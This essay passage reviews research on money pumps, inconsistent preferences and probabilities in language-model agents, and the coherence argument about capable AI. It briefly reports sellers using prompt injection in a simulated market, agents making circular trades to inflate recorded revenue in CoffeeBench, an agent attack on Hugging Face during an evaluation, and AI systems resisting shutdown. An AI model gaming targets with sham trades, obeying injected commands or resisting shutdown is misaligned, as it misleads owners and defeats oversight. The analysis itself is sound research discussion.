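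Results for other tasks and models vary. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) had models judge long answers to questions and found cycles in 4.7% of tests for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. In *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025), older Llama models mostly chose transitively between gambles, and the exceptions were chat-tuned versions. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (2024) reported that preferences became less stable as models became more capable, but its test for preference cycles compared only GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4.

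A dealer can't profit much from cyclic preferences among jokes or moral dilemmas. The portfolios, which are the closest of these items to goods an agent might hold and trade, produced few cycles.

### Prices that don't add up

An agent can be vulnerable to a money pump even if it ranks the goods consistently. Suppose it would pay $40 to swap flight A for flight B and $30 to swap B for flight C, but when asked to compare A and C directly, it values C at $50 more than A. A dealer charges it $40 and then $30 to reach C, and pays it $50 to return to A. The agent has its original flight and is $20 poorer, although it always ranked C above B and B above A. The cycle is in its preferences over combinations of flights and money.

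Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, looked for such mismatches. They gave six models a description of a traveller's or tenant's tastes and asked how much the price of one flight, flat or hotel room would have to change to make it exactly as attractive as another. They compared each direct answer with the sum of the two answers that linked the same pair through a third offer. They also asked for the most the person would pay for each offer on its own, and checked whether these prices agreed with the answers about pairs. Each figure was an average over 15 separate answers.

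| Model | Direct answer and path disagree (of 96) | Of these tests, preferred offer reversed | Single prices and comparison disagree (of 48) | Of these tests, preferred offer reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 66 | 4 | 41 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 51 | 1 | 37 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 37 | 0 | 40 | 1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 38 | 0 | 31 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53 | 2 | 42 | 5 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 6 | 0 | 20 | 1 |

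The counts include only differences too large to put down to chance. Qwen's count is probably low because its answers varied so much that few mismatches stood out from the noise, so it doesn't show that Qwen's prices were the most consistent. When the researchers fitted a single set of values to all of a model's answers, Qwen's answers about hotels were the furthest from the fit, by about 45% of the typical price.

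The last two columns resemble people's preference reversals. Here too, a dealer could profit only if he could make the agent trade on both its stated prices and its comparisons. An agent that states a price for each hotel room but decides by comparing rooms would never make the trades based on its stated prices, which are half of those the dealer needs.

Trading costs would remove many of the remaining opportunities. The models' answers missed the best-fitting values by an average of $8 to $18 for flights and $104 to $247 for hotels. An airline's change fee could easily exceed the flight error. Nobody bought or sold anything in this study, and the models were estimating somebody else's preferences, as a shopping agent would have to.

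### Contradictory probabilities

An agent that bets or trades in prediction markets also needs consistent probabilities. Andrews and Sarkar tested fifteen models by calculating how much an arbitrageur could win for certain by betting at each model's probabilities. One model gave a 40% chance that a share would fall slightly, a 38.33% chance that it would rise slightly, and an 81.67% chance that it would do one or the other. The first two add up to 78.33%, so an arbitrageur could buy bets on the two separate events for 78.33 cents, sell a bet on the combined event for 81.67 cents, and keep 3.34 cents whatever happened.

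With more events, the best combination of bets is harder to see, so the researchers had a computer find it by solving:

guaranteed profit = the largest value, over all sets of bets b, of the smallest value, over all outcomes j, of the sum over events i of b(i) × (M(i, j) − p(i))

Here p(i) is the model's probability for event i, and M(i, j) is 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't. The bet b(i) is negative if the arbitrageur bets against event i. The bet sizes can total at most $1, so the arbitrageur in the example stakes a third of a dollar on each event and makes 1.1 cents.

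For each share and date, the models gave probabilities for 14 events, each in a separate session. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2% of the stake for GPT-OSS-120B to 19.9% for Mistral Small 3.2. The models' accuracy differed far less, although the more consistent models tended to be more accurate.

Irrelevant remarks made GPT-OSS-120B much easier to exploit. In two of the most harmful, a person said they felt really optimistic or had a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. Someone bargaining with an agent could easily slip such a remark into the conversation. The wording of the request would then cause the loss, even if the agent's forecasts were nearly consistent without the remark.

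When the researchers in the same study asked GPT-OSS-120B about all 14 events at once, the guaranteed profit fell almost to zero. An agent that posts betting prices could therefore write out all its prices together and correct them before anyone sees them. This is harder when different customers ask about different events in separate sessions, which is the situation the main test was designed to imitate.

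### Has anyone pumped a language model?

According to *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026), Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper found in 2025 that language models were "directly exploitable" through Dutch books built from their probabilities and money pumps built from their intransitive rankings. This is evidence that some models can be exploited, but none of the losses in the market trials below came from a money pump.

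The philosophical paper *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* goes further, arguing that anything that works by predicting the next word must have intransitive preferences and incoherent probabilities. If so, better training could never remove every money pump. But an exploiter couldn't learn from a proof of inconsistency where the inconsistency lies or how much money he could make from it. Its size can also vary widely among models that all predict the next word, as the hundredfold difference between the most and least exploitable forecasters shows.

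### Buying dinner in a simulated market

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) describes a simulated market in which some agents shopped for customers and others sold for businesses. In the larger version, 100 customers wanted particular dishes and amenities, and 300 restaurants competed for their orders. The shopping agents searched for restaurants, exchanged messages with the sellers' agents, received proposals and paid.

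The researchers scored each purchase as follows:

benefit to the customer = value of the meal × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the restaurant supplies every dish and amenity the customer asked for, and 0 otherwise. The value of a meal is set at twice its average price. If a meal costs $20 on average, a customer who gets it for $18 gains $22. If the restaurant lacks the outdoor seating she asked for, she loses the whole $18.

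GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash came very close to the best possible result when they saw the three restaurants that best matched the request. They did worse when they had to find restaurants with an ordinary text search. As the list of search results grew from three restaurants to 100, customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

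Most agents contacted only a few restaurants no matter how many they saw, so they often ended up with worse ones when the list was longer. They also tended to accept the first proposal they received. The researchers estimate that responding quickly therefore helped a seller 10 to 30 times as much as offering better quality. An agent with perfectly consistent preferences could suffer these losses too, because they came from the search results and the order of the offers.

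Qwen3-14b, a weaker model, failed differently. In the seven trials that the researchers examined by hand, it sometimes stopped before paying and sometimes made too many purchases with no basis for choosing them. The extra purchases came from poor control over its own actions, and there was no sign that a seller had led it round a cycle.

Bansal and colleagues also tested manipulation. Some restaurants claimed awards they hadn't won, invented reviews, or warned of food poisoning at their rivals. Others used prompt injection, hiding commands in their descriptions to make the customer's agent choose them. A buyer who pays more because of a fake award loses money to false information, and one who responds to alarming language loses it to persuasion. A seller can try any of these tactics without knowing the buyer's preferences.

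Nobody could have run a money pump in this market, because its rules gave agents no way to return or resell a meal. The trial is good evidence about how agents lose money when they shop, but it can't show whether they would resist a money pump in a market where they could trade goods back.

The preference for early proposals also weakens the protection buyers get from competition. If agents take the first acceptable offer, sellers have more reason to answer quickly than to lower their prices.

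### Coffee that goes round in a circle

Circular trades appeared in *CoffeeBench* (2026), a simulated economy in which agents run coffee businesses. Two roasters were each told to reach a revenue target. When both were copies of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, each sold the other 30 kg of roasted coffee at $1,000 a kilo in every run, about 60 times the market price. Each recorded $30,000 of revenue and ended up with as much coffee as before.

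When Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 ran the second firm, GPT-6 Astra proposed the same kind of exchange on the first day. Claude declined because the revenue would have "no real economic substance". Claude had the same target, so the target alone doesn't explain the trades.

The two payments cancelled out, so neither firm lost anything to the other, although the list of transactions looks like a money pump. The trades are not evidence that either agent had cyclic preferences, since both wanted more recorded revenue and got it. Owners or lenders could lose by relying on the misleading revenue figure.

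Two copies of GPT-6 Astra also made such trades under a profit target, when the accounting rules didn't require firms to revalue their stock at the end of the period. Under those rules, a firm can record a large profit on the coffee it sells while the coffee it buys stays in the accounts at $1,000 a kilo. Anyone searching agents' records for money pumps would need to exclude trades like these, because they serve the purpose the agents were given.

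### How much agents buy

When Bansal and colleagues wrote in October 2025, agents were already appearing on both sides of consumer markets. OpenAI's Operator could use shopping websites as a person would, and Amazon's Rufus answered customers' questions. Each was designed on the assumption that it would be dealing with a human. Google had also worked with more than 60 organizations, including Mastercard and PayPal, to develop a payment protocol for agents, which uses digitally signed "Mandates" for purchases that an agent starts.

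The number of purchases that agents make is a poor measure of their exposure to money pumps. A million grocery orders a day would give an exploiter almost no opportunity, because agents don't trade the food back. A much smaller number of agents that resell tickets or move savings between funds could be more exposed. The most useful figure would be how often agents pay to get back something they recently gave up, adjusted for changes in their owners' needs.

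### Whether money pumps will become common

Buchanan and Foster warn that if an agent's choices form a cycle, whoever it trades with can systematically take money from its owner. This will probably happen more often as agents take over more trading. Offers cost almost nothing, and an exploiter can test a model privately as often as he likes before approaching anyone's agent. He can then use what he has learned on every copy of the model. Owners may not notice losses of a few dollars, just as people forget subscriptions they are still paying for.

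However, the models in Buchanan and Foster's study rarely formed cycles among portfolios, even though they couldn't reason before answering. Andrews describes other tests in which models violated the axioms widely but complied substantially better when they used more reasoning. Developers can also change preferences directly. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B towards each of two attitudes to risk, one almost neutral and one more cautious, and its choices closely matched the target each time. Andrews and Sarkar think developers could also reduce incoherence by training models to consider related questions together.

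These remedies work best on inconsistencies that developers know about. An exploiter who finds one first earns more the longer it lasts. Suppose 10,000 copies of an agent each lose $1.80 a day. If the developer notices after a week, the exploiter has made $126,000, before subtracting the cost of finding the cycle. If a rule against buying back recently sold goods stops each copy after two swaps, and each swap earns the exploiter 60 cents, he makes $12,000 and can't repeat the trick on the same copies.

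Exploiters also have easier ways to take money from agents. A restaurant that gets its proposal in first can charge $25 for a $20 meal. To run a money pump, it would have to find a cycle, take the meal back and persuade the customer's agent to trade again. Sellers who can profit from simple overcharging have little reason to look for cyclic preferences, so agents could lose a lot of money in ordinary purchases while money pumps remain rare. That would change if agents compared offers carefully while trading large amounts of resaleable goods, because the simpler tricks would earn less and exploiting a cycle would earn more.

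## Whether the rarity of money pumps weakens the case for coherent AI

A well-known argument holds that capable AI systems will have coherent preferences because the threat of exploitation will remove incoherent ones. This argument is weaker if money pumps stay rare even as AI agents trade more.

Omohundro made the argument in 2007 and 2008, and Yudkowsky later developed it. In outline, it goes as follows:

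1. If an agent violates the axioms of expected utility theory, it would accept some series of trades that leaves it with a sure loss.
2. Sufficiently capable AI systems will not accept such trades.
3. Sufficiently capable AI systems will therefore satisfy the axioms, and so will act as if they were maximizing expected utility.

"As if" means that the system need not calculate utilities, as long as it chooses as though it had. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, notes that people who make this argument typically go on to suggest that such systems will seek power and resources and resist shutdown.

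The case for the second premise is that developers work hard to make AI systems more capable, keep the best ones, and use AI to improve them further. Paying for nothing is a form of incompetence, so this process should remove it too. Yudkowsky's own conclusion is more cautious than the outline. In a summary quoted by Richard Ngo in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), he says that strong enough optimization should remove the coherence violations that people could easily predict. A system could therefore have cyclic preferences and still fit his description if people couldn't predict where the cycles were.

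### Avoiding losses without a complete ranking

Thornley rejects the first premise. His main counterexample is an agent that violates completeness, the axiom that an agent can compare any two options. The agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album, and still has none when a dollar is added to the egg. If it holds the egg and a dollar, it might swap both for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone, ending up a dollar poorer.

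The agent can avoid this loss by refusing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Once it has given up the egg and the dollar, it won't accept the egg alone. Thornley proves that this rule never forces the agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers. Such an agent can therefore avoid this kind of money pump without acting like an expected utility maximizer.

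The rule would also stop the three-good agent, but only by making it refuse a trade it wants. After paying $1 to swap A for C, the agent would want to pay another $1 to swap C for B. The rule would forbid that trade because the agent would rather have kept A than have B and $2 less.

One critic asked Thornley for a realistic example of a powerful, economically useful system with incomplete preferences. The philosopher Adam Bales suspects that the argument for completeness succeeds if the aim is only to model how AI systems behave. He finds a clearer gap in the argument for continuity. An agent that violates this axiom might pay a penny to avoid any chance, however small, of a terrible outcome. This may be unwise, but it isn't a sure loss, because the agent gets a lower risk for its penny.

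### Who would exploit a capable system

Bales mainly objects to the second premise, and his objection depends on the system's environment. He argues that a system gains nothing from being immune to exploitation that would never happen. To exploit a system's preferences, someone has to know what they are, want to take advantage of them, and have the right goods. If a system has cyclic preferences involving a rare mineral, for instance, only someone with access to the mineral can profit from them.

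Consistent preferences also do little to protect an agent from the usual methods of exploitation. Employers can rely on economic power, fraudsters on false information, investors on knowing more about the stock market, and states on the threat of force. All of these work on an agent that satisfies every axiom, so someone who couldn't run a money pump could try one of them instead. The restaurants in the simulated market, for example, profited from fake awards and quick offers.

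Some exploiters have no alternative to a money pump, though. A dealer who has no power over the agent and won't lie to it could still run one, since the agent accepts each trade voluntarily and knows what it is getting. Bales allows for such cases and claims only that immunity to money pumps is less beneficial than it seems.

He also points out that successful institutions tolerate inconsistency. Companies compete in ruthless markets, but their boards often decide by majority vote, which can produce cycles. Democracies compete with other states, but one government might prefer X to Y, the next Y to Z, and the one after that Z to X.

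Bales considers this evidence suggestive but not decisive. Boards may keep majority voting because cycles seldom arise. If so, the boards' success is weak evidence about how much they would lose from a cycle. Majority cycles were rare in the surveys of national elections.

His other suggestive point is that people violate the axioms in various ways, while many animals come close to satisfying them. More intelligent agents may have more detailed preferences, which are harder to keep consistent. But the comparison is fair only if people and animals face equally complicated choices, and the mice that chose consistently were comparing rewards that differed in only one feature.

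### An exploiter who searches

Defenders of the argument can reply that an exploiter deliberately looks for inconsistencies in an agent's preferences rather than encountering them by chance. The agent's average behaviour in ordinary surroundings may therefore be a misleading guide to how safe it is from exploitation.

Suppose an AI system can compare 1,000 goods, and its preferences form a cycle in one in every thousand groups of three. Its owner might never notice, but an exploiter with his own copy of the system would need to test only about 1,000 groups to find a cycle. That takes about 3,000 comparisons, or $30 at a cent each.

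But the developer can run the same search. If it removes enough cycles to leave one cycle per million groups, the exploiter's search costs $30,000 on average. About 166 cycles would remain among the 166 million possible groups, but finding one might cost more than exploiting it would earn. The threat of exploitation would then give the developer little reason to remove the rest.

Bales concedes that an agent can lose without an exploiter if events happen to lead it through a bad sequence of choices. He argues that this is a reason for immunity only to sequences that are likely to arise naturally. An adversary could target any inconsistency, so the case for full coherence depends much more on adversaries than the case for partial coherence does. He leaves open whether AI systems would be better than people at exploiting each other, for example because one might access another's source code.

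### What consistency would cost

Even if immunity to money pumps has some benefit, a developer has to weigh it against the effort and computation it requires. Bales notes that effort spent on making a system's preferences consistent could instead go into, say, improving its financial reasoning, which would protect it from better-informed traders. Maximizing expected utility exactly can also take an impractical amount of computation if the system distinguishes between very many possible situations. He doesn't think this rules out coherent systems, since they could use a cruder description of the world or approximate the right answer.

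Cyclic preferences can also cause a problem when an AI system that has them helps to design its successor. Suppose the system prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. To make the successor consistent, it has to drop or reverse one of these preferences. If the successor prefers A to C, it will pay to replace C with A, even though the original system prefers C. The original system therefore has a reason to keep the cycle.

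Thorstad (2021), in *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition*, argues that agents with limited time and computing power often have to choose between consistent decisions and good ones. In one of his examples, someone is choosing between three cars with automatic transmission:

| Car | Price | Safety rating |
|---|---|---|
| A | $19,000 | 4 stars |
| B | $18,600 | 2.5 stars |
| C | $17,800 | 1 star |

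A buyer who always takes the cheapest automatic car is consistent, but would accept a much more dangerous car to save a few dollars. A better rule is to choose the safer car when prices differ by less than $1,000, and the cheaper car otherwise. A buyer who follows this rule chooses A over B and B over C, because each pair is close in price and the first car is safer. But C is $1,200 cheaper than A, so the buyer chooses C over A, which completes a cycle.

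A buyer with a little more patience could avoid both problems by valuing each star at, say, $500 and subtracting the stars' total value from the price. The adjusted prices are $17,000 for A, $17,350 for B and $17,300 for C, which gives a consistent ranking that takes safety into account. The tradeoff is therefore more relevant to decisions with too many options or features to score this way. Thorstad says it occurs often, not always. As computing becomes cheaper, AI systems should be able to avoid it in more cases.

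### Circles that an agent might want

The argument's conclusion may also predict less than it appears to. Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, points out that any behaviour at all maximizes some utility function. To construct one, let h be everything that has happened so far and a the agent's next action:

U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

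A robot that only twitches on the floor gets the highest possible utility under a function that rewards it for doing whatever it does. So even if we know that a system acts as if it were maximizing expected utility, we can't tell whether it will seek power or just twitch unless we also know something about its preferences.

The same flexibility affects what counts as a money pump. Ngo returns to the traveller who goes round San Francisco, San Jose and Berkeley, this time paying $50 for each leg. If we define outcomes as complete histories of the world, the traveller may like round trips and have willingly paid $150 for one, so the spending need not be a loss.

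We could instead define outcomes as states of the world at a single moment, so that returning to San Francisco counts as getting back to the start. But this rules out some reasonable goals, such as an author's wish that at least one person read her book every year for a thousand years. We couldn't tell from any snapshot of the world whether she had succeeded, because the records of earlier readers might be lost or false. The traveller also never returns to exactly the same state, because he is older and has new memories.

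Ngo concludes that we should stop using formal coherence to predict behaviour and instead ask whether a system is goal-directed in a more informal sense. He later added that he was no longer confident his two definitions were useful, though he stood by the post's overall argument.

Whether a circular trip is a mistake thus depends partly on the traveller. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that we should look at what an agent actually wants, not only at what its behaviour could be consistent with. She imagines an AI assistant that agrees to a gym membership at $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then saves $1 by agreeing to use the gym only in the evenings, so that its owner now pays $6 a week for evening access alone.

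If the assistant wants its owner to have more money and a better membership, it has a reason to change how it decides, even though an observer could describe these three decisions as exactly what it preferred. Grace describes three ways such reasons could make agents more coherent, none of which requires anyone to run a money pump. The agent may reform its own preferences, the people or processes that produce it may do so, or it may lose out to more coherent competitors.

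Her approach also covers some agents whose preferences are consistent when described in more detail. Suppose an assistant values red balls more on Tuesdays. One Tuesday, it buys a red ball for $15 just after its owner refused to pay $13 for one. The assistant is consistent by its own standards, but together they could have had the ball for $2 less. The owner therefore has a reason to change or replace the assistant.

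Grace doesn't claim to know how strong these pressures are. They have not made people fully coherent in hundreds of thousands of years, and they may not apply at all to a system that has nothing like preferences.

### Waste as a source of pressure

Grace thinks more coherent agents will tend to be more goal-directed because they waste less effort working against themselves. She compares an incoherent agent to a company that keeps changing its chief executive, expanding into textiles one week and cutting everything outside its main business the next. The company wastes money even if nobody tries to exploit its changes of direction.

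*Agency and Coherence* describes how selection could act on such waste. In its example, a population of replicators, things that copy themselves, has randomly assigned reflexes. Some of the reflexes form a cycle, turning one situation into a second, the second into a third, and the third back into the first. If resources are scarce, replicators that use them up going around the cycle should leave fewer copies than those that use them to reproduce. Selection would not favor removing a cycle that uses no resources.

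Yudkowsky applied a similar idea to AI training in a 2026 reply to Shah. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, and training strengthens the ones that lead to higher rewards. A system could in theory strongly prefer histories in which it goes round in circles, but Yudkowsky argues that training would remove such preferences because circling leads to worse results. He thinks this also explains why animals usually behave as if they ranked what they want.

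The strength of this pressure depends on how the training scores delay. Suppose a system earns a reward of 1 for reaching a destination, and each extra step reduces the reward by 1%. One unnecessary three-step circle lowers the reward to 0.99³, or about 0.97, so training would only slightly favour a system that avoids it. But a system without memory that always takes the same action in the same place would go round forever and earn nothing, so training would tend strongly to break the circle. If delay carried no penalty, training would put no pressure on a system that went round once and then continued to its destination.

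Yudkowsky also cites the attack that OpenAI's agents carried out on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The attack is evidence that AI agents can pursue an outcome effectively over many steps. But it didn't test whether their preferences were cyclic, and an agent can break into a company while having cyclic preferences about something else.

Another participant in the discussion replied that Yudkowsky's argument needs the separate premise that the system cares about outcomes. Training that rewards outcomes may well make this true, but the axioms don't guarantee it. He gave the example of a school class playing a stock-market game, where the pupils don't care how much pretend money they finish with and only want share prices to show funny numbers such as 666. Anyone who did want the money would find plenty of easy arbitrage.

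A defender of the argument answered that these pupils would quickly run out of money, leaving the more coherent players to set the prices. This is plausible if nobody tops up the pupils' accounts. But prices would then become consistent because the pupils had stopped trading, and the pupils might still like 666 as much as before. Competition changes the population of AI systems only if those that lose money are also taken out of use, and a developer might keep one running because it is good at something else.

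### The money pump as a sign of a fault

Some philosophers would say that the frequency of money pumps is irrelevant. Gustafsson treats a possible money pump as evidence that the preferences behind it are irrational. Brian Skyrms and David Christensen similarly interpret Dutch books as signs of a fault in a person's beliefs, rather than as warnings about losing money to bookmakers.

The language model's probabilities for small movements in a share price didn't add up, so they in effect put two prices on the same bet. For Skyrms, this inconsistency is the fault, and the bets only make it easy to see. Christensen likewise holds that such beliefs are defective, even in someone who never bets, because they would make a losing set of bets look fair.

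This reading answers Bales's objection if the question is whether an agent with cyclic preferences is rational, because those preferences are contradictory even if nobody profits from them. But a prediction that AI will be coherent also requires some process that would find and correct the contradiction. One model's forecasts were more consistent when researchers asked about all the events at once than when they asked in separate sessions. The same standard of rationality applied in both cases, but the related questions appeared together only in the first.

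Thornley shows that the two kinds of conclusion also need different premises. In his argument for completeness, Gustafsson assumes that whether a choice is rational depends only on the options still available to the agent, not on those it has passed up. That assumption is defensible as a standard for rational choice, but forecasting behaviour requires assuming that AI systems will in fact ignore the options they have passed up. Under Thornley's rule for the egg and the album, a system takes those options into account, and it has a good reason to follow the rule because doing so prevents the loss.

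An AI system could be capable without being rational in the philosophers' sense. "Capable" usually means good at getting results, and a system might get excellent results while having a preference cycle that never affects them. If we define capability to include perfect coherence, then capable systems are coherent by definition, but we have no reason to expect that the systems people build will be capable in that sense.

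Grace suggests that a system could correct itself if it noticed its incoherence, cared about it and had the means to change. She adds that it isn't clear whether a truly incoherent agent should, by its own standards, want to reform. It is likewise unclear whether the system that would have to give up its preference for C over A should want to do so.

### Coherence where exploitation is likely

Bales ends up with a weaker thesis, that pressure to avoid exploitation may push AI systems closer to maximizing expected utility, especially in situations they often face where exploitation is a serious risk. Since they will operate among people, they might become immune mainly to the kinds of exploitation people can carry out. This would provide much of the benefit of full coherence with fewer resources.

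Training could produce the same pattern without an exploiter. A system that learns to trade currencies loses rewards if its prices are inconsistent, but its training may never require it to compare jokes or moral dilemmas. We would then expect consistent choices in situations similar to its training, and perhaps cycles elsewhere. The tests of language models loosely fit this pattern, since models formed few cycles among investment portfolios and some formed cycles in moral dilemmas. But the researchers used different models and methods for the two subjects, so the comparison is only suggestive.

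A system that learns to avoid losses in one market might learn a general habit of checking for inconsistency, or only a rule that works in that market. The experiments on people gave mixed evidence. The consistency people learned from arbitrage spread to other lotteries, but they learned less of it from ordinary repeated markets.

Some defenders of the original argument already accept something close to the weaker thesis. One of Thornley's critics says it is easy to imagine an extremely powerful AI system that satisfies the axioms except in one tiny matter that never comes up. Another defender says the standard prediction is only that AI systems will be coherent enough in practice that we can't, for example, rely on their incoherence to shut them down.

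People trying to shut down a system that resists would look hard for any inconsistency they could exploit. Whether the system would be coherent then depends on what it had learned beforehand. If its training had included many contests with people trying to outwit it, we would expect few useful inconsistencies under the weaker thesis. If it had learned consistency only by trading, its preferences about being shut down might never have come under the same pressure.
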